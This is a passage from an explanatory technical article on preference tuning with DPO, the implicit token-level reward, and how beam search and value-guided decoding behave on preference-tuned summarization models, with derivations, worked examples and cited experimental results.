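# Beam search on preference-tuned language models: the implicit reward, the gains on summaries, and why wide beams give worse and longer answers

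## What are preference tuning and beam search?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more probable. Beam search is a way of generating text from a trained model. It extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps those with the highest probability under the model. Preference tuning changes the probabilities that beam search uses to rank these candidates.

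### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token. A decoding procedure picks one entry and appends it, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the steps:

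$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "cats are playful.", whose log-probability is the sum of four terms: one for "cats", one for "are" after "cats", and so on to the full stop. If these tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the answer would have a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.4. No probability exceeds 1, so no logarithm is positive, and an extra token can never raise the total.

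The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which completes the answer when decoding picks it. The length of an answer therefore depends on how probable this token is at each step compared with the other tokens, up to any maximum the operator sets.

### The reference model and the reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses fixes this, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The fine-tuned model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

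*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a weakness of fine-tuning on demonstrations. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and it rewards imitating poor demonstrations as well as good ones. To produce comparison data, people instead read two answers to each prompt and mark one as preferred ($y_w$, for "win") and the other as dispreferred ($y_l$, for "lose").

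To turn such choices into numbers, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a person's choice depends on the two rewards as follows:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

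The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

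In the classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the language model to earn a high reward from it. They subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

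The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

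This objective has an exact solution. Write $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and gather the terms. For each prompt the objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The first has a reference probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0, and the second has a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. The probability that $\pi^*$ gives the second answer is 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta =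 0.1$.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula defines the best model, but we can't compute it directly in practice because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF therefore approximates it by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and updates the model. This takes a lot of memory because, by Wang and colleagues' count, four models are loaded at once: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward.

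Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), avoids all this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices that involves nothing except the probabilities of two language models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and write $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log ratio of an answer. The DPO loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for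 the person's actual choice, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l))}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the loss of a two-way classifier that predicts which answer the person chose. Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log ratios are zero, the prediction for every pair is 50%, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the other. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the current model gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it already orders correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

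They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that differs only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This expression is the implicit reward of a DPO model, and it splits into one term per token because log-probabilities add up over tokens. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation and lists simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's advantages over RLHF.

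### Decoding

Training sets a language model's probabilities, and decoding uses them to produce an answer. Checking every possible answer to find the most probable one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{141}$ answers of 30 tokens.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. This requires little compute, but an early choice can rule out a more probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with an answer of probability 0.18, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36.

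Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting first flattens or sharpens the distribution, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Some variants draw only from the most probable tokens, because unlikely ones can make the text incoherent. Sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text because its outputs are more varied.

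Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ complete answers, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with this strong baseline, drawing the answers from the reference model. In their dialogue task, the benefit levelled off at 128 answers per prompt, a number they considered impractical.

Beam search also compares candidates, but it does so while they are still under construction. The number of partial answers that it keeps is the beam width, $k$. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) contains a formal definition, which amounts to this procedure:

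1. Start from the prompt with an empty answer, whose score is 0.
2. Extend every partial answer on the beam by every token in the vocabulary. The score of each extension is the score of its parent plus the log-probability of the new token.
3. Keep the $k$ extensions with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Move any of these that ends with the end-of-sequence token to a list of finished answers, and do not extend it further.
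5. Repeat from step 2 until the list holds $k$ finished answers, then return the one with the highest score.

In the example above, a beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, so it finds the answer with probability 0.36. A beam of width 1 is greedy decoding. Wider beams cover more of the possible answers, but at any practical width the search can still discard the beginning of the best one. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the width (Xie, 2017, *Neural Text Generation*), and widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough (*Foundations of Large Language Models*).

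The stopping rule in step 5 affects how deep the search goes. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues pointed out in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that widely used software, including Hugging Face Transformers, stops as soon as the number of finished answers reaches the beam width. Under that rule, a wider beam also tends to search deeper because it must collect more finished answers before stopping.

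Every token lowers the total log-probability, so the plain score favors short answers. Xie illustrates this with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that breaks off halfway, where the sentence could already end. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that widening the beam makes the bias worse, because a more thorough search is better at finding the short candidates.

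The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens $m$, or by a power of it, before comparing answers. A 10-token answer with a total of −5 beats a 20-token answer with a total of −8 on the plain score, but loses on the average per token, −0.5 against −0.4. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists two other corrections in common use. One adds a constant bonus for each word. The other, from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), divides the score by

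$$\frac{(5+m)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the score unchanged and larger values favor longer answers. In Google's English-to-French tests this correction alone raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.2 at the best setting. After the engineers had refined the model further with reinforcement learning, the same correction made almost no difference, a first hint that tuning on a reward can change how a model's scores depend on length.

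### Reddit summaries and a model as judge

The standard test bed for this research is summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a short summary labeled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). In one post, for example, a 20-year-old asks for advice before a first date at the beach, and a good summary has to convey the date, the nerves and the question of what to bring. Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million posts with such summaries and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, a limit meant to reduce the influence of length on judgments of quality. They then released 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The models tuned on human feedback still wrote longer summaries than the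 supervised ones, and the difference in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so later experiments often use a strong language model instead. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's summary to a comparison summary. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO, both at temperature zero. In a direct comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 67% of judgments, and human raters agreed with each other on 65%. When the prompt asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A prompt that also asked for concision brought its win rates closer to the human ones.

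In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) applied beam search to DPO models trained on these data. A beam of five improved the summaries, while wider beams made them longer and worse. The added length is odd because a search for likelihood normally errs toward short answers, and the drop in quality is odd because GPT-4 as a judge leans toward long ones.

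## How does a preference-tuned model score each token?

The implicit reward of a DPO model splits into one term per token, but the people who supplied the training data compared only whole answers, so it is not obvious what a single token's score measures. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) treats text generation as a sequence of decisions. In this account, a token's score is any reward for the token itself plus the change it makes to the value of the unfinished answer.

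### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the rule that leads from one state to the next, and the reward for each action. In text generation, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state $s_{t+1}$, so transitions are deterministic. An answer ends with the end-of-sequence token, after which there is no further reward. Because text only grows, the process never returns to an earlier state. The states form a tree with the prompt at the root, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf.

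The derivation of DPO in the previous section treated the choice of a whole answer as a single action and did not use this tree. Rafailov and colleagues instead gave every token its own reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and defined an answer's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards. The usual RLHF setup, in which a reward model scores the finished answer, is the special case where every token except the last has a reward of zero. The Bradley-Terry model applies as before, with these sums in place of $r(x,y)$.

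The penalty for straying from the reference model also splits into tokens, since it is a difference of log-probabilities. Each token therefore contributes $r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ to the objective. The best achievable total from a given point onward obeys two equations, known as the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

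$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

The value function $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected future reward, minus the penalty, when the best policy continues from the unfinished answer $s_t$. It is zero for a finished answer. The Q-function $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same quantity given that the next token is $a_t$, except that by convention it leaves out the term $-\beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which $V^*$ includes.

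The second equation is a "soft" maximum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $V^*(s_t)$ approaches the largest $Q^*$ among the possible next tokens. At larger $\beta$ the other tokens count too. The policy that attains this value is

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

In principle, one can solve the equations backwards. Every finished answer has value zero, which gives $Q^*$ for the last tokens, then $V^*$ one step earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

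The score of a token follows in two lines. Taking logarithms of the policy gives $\beta \log \pi^* = Q^* - V^*$. Replacing $Q^*$ with the right side of the first Bellman equation and moving the reference term across gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of the token. If only complete answers earn a reward, then $r$ is zero until the last token, and the implicit reward of every earlier token is the change in $V^*$. Summing the identity over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the answer's total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt alone. This value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the constant that dropped out of the DPO loss in the previous section, so the token-level derivation leads to the same loss.

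### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and every answer has two tokens. The reference model starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A it writes a1 (0.8) or a2 (0.2), and after B it writes b1 (0.9) or b2 (0.1). Only complete answers receive a reward, which is 0 for Aa1, $\ln 3$ for Aa2, $\ln 2$ for Bb1 and 0 for Bb2.

With $\beta = 1$, the two Bellman equations combine into $V^*(s) = \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a) + V^*(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state after token $a$. Working backwards:

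$$V^*(A) = \ln(0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3) = \ln 1.4 \approx 0.34$$

$$V^*(B) = \ln(0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1) = \ln 1.9 \approx 0.64$$

$$V^*(\text{start}) = \ln(0.6 \times 1.4 + 0.4 \times 1.9) = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$$

The best policy chooses A as the first token with probability $0.6 \times 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.525$ and B with probability 0.475. Each token's log ratio equals the change in $V^*$ from choosing it. For A, $V^*(A) - V^*(\text{start}) = \ln(0.525/0.6) \approx -0.13$, and for B, $V^*(B) - V^*(\text{start}) = \ln(0.475/0.4) \approx 0.17$.

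| Answer | Reward | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Probability under $\pi^*$ | Score of first token | Score of second token | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.47 |
| Aa2 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.225 | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Bb1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bb2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.17 | −0.64 | −0.47 |

Every total is the answer's reward minus 0.47. Token b1 completes an answer with reward 0.69 but scores only 0.05, because the reference model writes b1 nine times out of ten after B, and $V^*(B)$ already includes most of that reward. Most of the credit therefore goes to B, which earned no reward of its own. Token A scores below zero even though the best answer begins with it, because the reference model rarely follows A with a2. A token's score thus also depends on what the reference model is likely to write after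 it.

A negative score doesn't mean a token is bad, either. Averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, the score at any position is $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is below zero whenever the two models differ. In the example, the average for the first token is about −0.01. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, and the average score of those answers then has to fall during training. Rafailov and colleagues observed this on the Reddit summaries, where the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred answers both declined while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the reward of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

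### Why the split among tokens is not unique

A language model computes one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing each one by a temperature, exponentiating it, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At temperature $\beta$, this is the formula for $\pi^*$, with the logits as $Q^*$ and $\beta$ times the logarithm of that sum as $V^*$. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward. Solving the first Bellman equation for $r$ gives that reward.

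Rafailov and colleagues proved that this correspondence is one-to-one (their Lemma 1). Each Q-function determines a reward by the formula just described. Conversely, two different rewards always have different Q-functions. If we go backwards from the ends of the answers to the first token where the rewards differ, all later rewards agree. The values after that token therefore agree too, so the Q-functions must differ at that token. The proof depends on text never returning to an earlier state.

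The result also holds for a network with random weights, though the corresponding reward may be erratic and unrelated to what people want. Preference tuning has to find a model whose reward matches people's choices.

Those choices leave some of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to all the logits in one state does not change any probability, but it changes the reward, because it lowers the reward for the token that leads into the state and raises the reward of every token that can follow. In the worked example, one could pay 0.5 for writing B and take 0.5 off the rewards of both b1 and b2. Every answer would keep its total and $\pi^*$ would stay the same. In general, one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential function, and define

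$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each token does not change the optimal policy. Over a complete answer the intermediate terms cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished answers, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt and so does not affect the predicted preferences. Comparisons of complete answers therefore determine the total reward up to a constant per prompt, but they cannot distinguish between token rewards that differ only by a potential function. The implicit reward is one of these token rewards, with $V^*$ as the potential.

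Rafailov and colleagues use this equivalence in their Theorem 1 to show that, as with whole-answer rewards, DPO's form of reward loses no generality for token-level rewards. The theorem assumes that both answers in a pair start from the same prompt and are complete. *RED* (2024) makes the similar point that DPO can implicitly perform any redistribution of an answer's reward among its tokens.

The theorem concerns what DPO can represent, but real training data do not fully determine the token scores. If the data fixed the total score for every possible answer, they would also fix every next-token probability, and the token scores would follow as in the table. But real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt. Suppose that people compared only Aa1 with Bb1 and preferred Bb1 two times out of three, which is what a reward difference of $\ln 2$ predicts. One model that fits this result exactly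 raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.57 and leaves the second tokens alone. Another that fits it exactly leaves the first tokens alone and cuts the probability of a1 after A from 0.8 to 0.4. The first model puts the whole difference on the opening token, and the second puts it on a1. The total score of Aa2, which was not compared with any other answer, is −0.34 under the first model and 1.10 under the second.

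*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the token scores "weakly identified" because training constrains only their sum over an answer. How that sum is divided among the tokens depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests that this generalization is sensitive to superficial changes in wording.

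### The salary example

Whether a trained model splits the reward sensibly is an empirical question. In reinforcement learning, dividing responsibility for a final result among the steps that led to it is called the credit assignment problem. Rafailov and colleagues studied this with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they tuned with DPO on the Reddit summary comparisons.

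In one post, the writer asked whether to negotiate an offer of 38k for an entry-level job after giving an expected salary of 38k to 45k in the interview. The researchers changed two details in a correct summary of this post, raising the offer to 250k and making the job a management position. They then colored each token in both summaries by its implicit reward. The two errors stood out separately, while the scores of the other tokens, including those after the wrong salary, barely changed. We would expect this from the identity above. Once the text contains the wrong salary, $V^*$ has already dropped, and each later token's score depends only on how that token changes $V^*$ from there.

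The researchers also planted words in summaries of two other posts. They put a "busted knee" in one about a runner with shin splints and an iPhone in one about buying a video camera, and the planted words again stood out.

This evidence is qualitative, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. It consists of colored text for three posts, with no count of how often the scores single out an error and no comparison with another method. The planted errors were also obvious, since the post plainly states an offer of 38k. Differences between two summaries in the training data are usually subtler.

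### Later tests of the token scores

Other researchers have since examined the same scores in other tasks, with weaker results. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows the scores for two answers to a prompt about sorting five numbers in descending order. DPO gave all tokens nearly uniform scores, although it scored a few wrong ones lower, such as a misplaced "13". The total implicit reward for each answer was more useful, ranking the preferred answer first in 72% of held-out pairs.

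Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, show a grade-school math problem on which DPO gave large scores to line breaks, in the correct and the incorrect solution alike, and overlooked the decisive dollar amounts. A single example proves little, so their larger experiment matters more. They used the token scores of several reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and measured its average accuracy on two sets of math problems:

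| Source of the reward | Trained with PPO | Trained with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| DPO token scores | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Reward model that scores whole answers | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Q-RM, a separate token-level reward model | 52.6% | 53.3% |

REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 45.3%. DPO's token scores therefore carried some useful information, but were no clear improvement on a single score for the whole answer. Q-RM, Chen and colleagues' own method, did considerably better. Yet on the grade-school problems, the DPO model was more accurate than Q-RM at picking the better of two complete solutions. Its total scores were good but it divided them poorly among the tokens, as one would expect if training constrains only the totals.

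Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested how well reward models could locate the mistaken step in a chain of mathematical reasoning. They scored each step by adding up its token log ratios. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the DPO reward had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, and has a maximum of 100) of 27.8 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 42.4 for one with 8 billion. They also trained a variant to predict whether the answer would be correct from the running total at every token, not just the last. It scored 39.1 and 45.6. The two methods were much closer at picking the best of several complete answers. With the small model, the DPO reward was 26.3% accurate and the variant 28.1%, and with the large one they were 46.7% and 46.8% accurate. The steps in ProcessBench were also formatted differently from the training data, which probably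 explains part of the DPO reward's weakness there.

The scores also change during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that the tokens with the largest scores early in training and those with the largest scores at the end overlapped by only 56%. They think that the odd scores in earlier studies come from unfinished training. To support this, they gave more weight during training to tokens with large and reliable scores. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following with a language model as judge, from 40.8% to 50.6%, compared with only 41.2% when the weights were computed once, near the start. But the method lowered the same model's rating on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9.

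Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each token's score fluctuated over the second half of training. Scores fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This is plausible because the score is a log ratio, so a small shift in probability can give an unlikely token a large score. If tuning moves a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.04, its log ratio is 0.69, while the same absolute change from 0.50 to 0.52 gives a log ratio of only 0.04.

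The most favorable later result comes from models without DPO training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares an instruction-tuned model's probabilities under two prompts, one that includes a user's preference (such as for mornings) and one that leaves it blank. The probabilities differed mainly on tokens related to the preference. This shows that log ratios between two versions of a model can be concentrated on the relevant tokens, but here the relevant concept is stated in the prompt, whereas in DPO it must be learned from comparisons.

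None of these studies examined the token scores of the summarization models that Rafailov and colleagues used for beam search. Together, they support the total score of a complete answer more strongly than the score of any single token. This matters for beam search, which has to rank answers before they are complete.

### Where in an answer the signal lies

Further evidence suggests that the scores matter most near the beginning of an answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained on what remained. In their motivating example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, the first sentence of each answer shows whether the answer is right, and the rest only justifies that sentence.

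Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was tuned with DPO and evaluated by its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. Before tuning, its win rate was 21.5%.

| Share of each answer kept | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 21.1% |

The second half of the answers thus made no measurable difference, but the first quarter alone produced no gain. Separate reward models showed a similar pattern. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full answers, 76.4% with the first 40%, and 69.9% with the first quarter. Since language models had written the answers in these datasets, Qi and colleagues repeated the reward model experiment with answers written by people. Accuracy was 70.1% with full answers, 70.6% with half, and 67.1% with a quarter.

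They then compared a DPO model with its reference model at each position in the DPO model's answers. The KL divergence between the two was highest in the first tokens and fell sharply afterwards. In a related experiment, they sampled the opening tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the reference model. For the same total divergence from the reference model, these answers had a higher reward than answers sampled from a blend of the two models at every token.

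The identity may explain this, because an opening that commits the answer to a claim or a tone can change $V^*$ a great deal, while later tokens mostly carry out what the opening has settled. But this explanation may not apply to summaries. Qi and colleagues kept a fixed proportion of each answer, so the longer answer in a pair stayed longer, and their models could still learn from length. Their measurements by position also covered answers of up to 500 tokens, whereas the Reddit summaries in the human comparisons are a few dozen tokens long. A late token can also still introduce a wrong fact, as the management position did.

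The signal also varies with how common a token is. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how well a separate reward model could predict people's choices between chatbot answers without the most frequent tokens. The reward model agreed with the human labels on 61.4% of pairs. The frequent tokens alone carried much less of the signal. Line breaks are presumably among the most frequent tokens in written solutions, so the large scores that Chen and colleagues found on them are more likely to be noise than a sign of what people preferred.

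## Why is search guided by this reward the same as search for likelihood?

A search for high-reward answers has to score answers before they are complete. Researchers often train a separate value model to estimate future reward and use its estimates to steer decoding. Rafailov and colleagues showed that an exactly tuned model makes the value model unnecessary, because ranking partial answers by reward and value gives the same order as ranking them by the tuned model's own probabilities. A search that uses these probabilities can still miss the answer with the highest reward, as likelihood search does on the small tree from the previous section.

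### Tree search with a value model

PPO's value model estimates the future reward, minus the penalty, if the current policy finishes a partial answer. Developers usually discard it after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of algorithm AlphaGo used to play Go.

To choose a single token, the algorithm runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 in the main experiments. Each simulation has four stages:

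1. **Selection.** The algorithm starts from the current text and moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a node that it has not explored. At each step it takes the token with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

   where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, $N$ counts earlier visits and $c$ is a constant. The formula favors tokens with a high estimated return and probable tokens that have had few visits.

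2. **Expansion.** The policy computes next-token probabilities at the new node, and the algorithm adds the 50 most probable tokens as branches.
3. **Evaluation.** The value model estimates the future reward from the new node. If the text is complete, the algorithm uses the actual reward.
4. **Backup.** The algorithm returns to the root and updates every Q on the path. Each becomes the token's own reward plus the average value found below it.

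After the last simulation, the algorithm picks the next token according to how many visits each candidate received, then starts again for the following token. The standard version sets Q to zero for untried tokens. Under PPO, Q can be in the tens, and this default then reduced the search to greedy decoding, so Liu and colleagues started untried tokens at the value of the parent node.

In one task, the model had to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, or a positive prompt in a negative tone. One prompt began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The PPO policy's most probable next token was "bad", which led to a negative ending, while the search chose "person" and reached a positive one. The success rates were:

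| Decoding of the same PPO model | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Human judges agreed that the search produced the desired tone more often, but they rated its continuations as less relevant to the prompt than the sampled ones. The gain was much smaller in a dialogue task, where the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75 and the win rate with human judges rose by 5 percentage points.

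On the tone task, replacing the value model with the reward model, which had learned only from complete texts, lowered the success rate. So did dropping the tree and choosing each token by its immediate value. Using more simulations together with more branches per node generally raised the success rate but made the text less fluent. With 50 simulations per token, the method is roughly 100 times slower than sampling if the program recomputes everything. Liu and colleagues noted that other algorithms, such as beam search, could replace the tree search.

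### Reweighting tokens by their value

A cheaper method leaves the reference model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities at each step. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a value model that they call a prefix scorer, and sampled each token from

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V_{\text{ref}}(s')}$$

Here $V_{\text{ref}}(s')$ is the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. They trained the scorer in two ways. In the first, they sampled answers from the reference model and taught the scorer to predict the final reward from every partial answer. In the second, they used the equality between the value of a partial answer and the average value of its one-token extensions, which lets the scorer learn from answers that a different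 model wrote.

They also tried the scorer on blocks of text. The reference model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats from there. This method reached the same reward as best-of-$n$ sampling with up to ten times fewer candidates.

The value in this method differs from $V^*$ in the Bellman equations. When only complete answers earn a reward, those equations reduce to

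$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

while $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the plain average of $r$. The exponential gives extra weight to rare high rewards. In the worked tree, where the reference model follows A with a2 (reward $\ln 3$) only one time in five, $V_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is 0.22 and $V^*(A)$ is 0.34. After B, where the good ending is also the usual one, the two are nearly equal, 0.62 and 0.64. With $\lambda = 1/\beta = 1$, controlled decoding therefore starts with A half the time, compared with 52.5% for the best policy.

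The difference arises because controlled decoding chooses each token as if the reference model would write the rest of the answer, even though the method also steers the later tokens. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective of RLHF and DPO. The two values agree in the limit of large $\beta$, where the best policy stays close to the reference model.

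### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues considered a search that extends the prompt by $K$ tokens and scores each path by its rewards, its probability under the reference model and the value of the text at the end:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_K)$$

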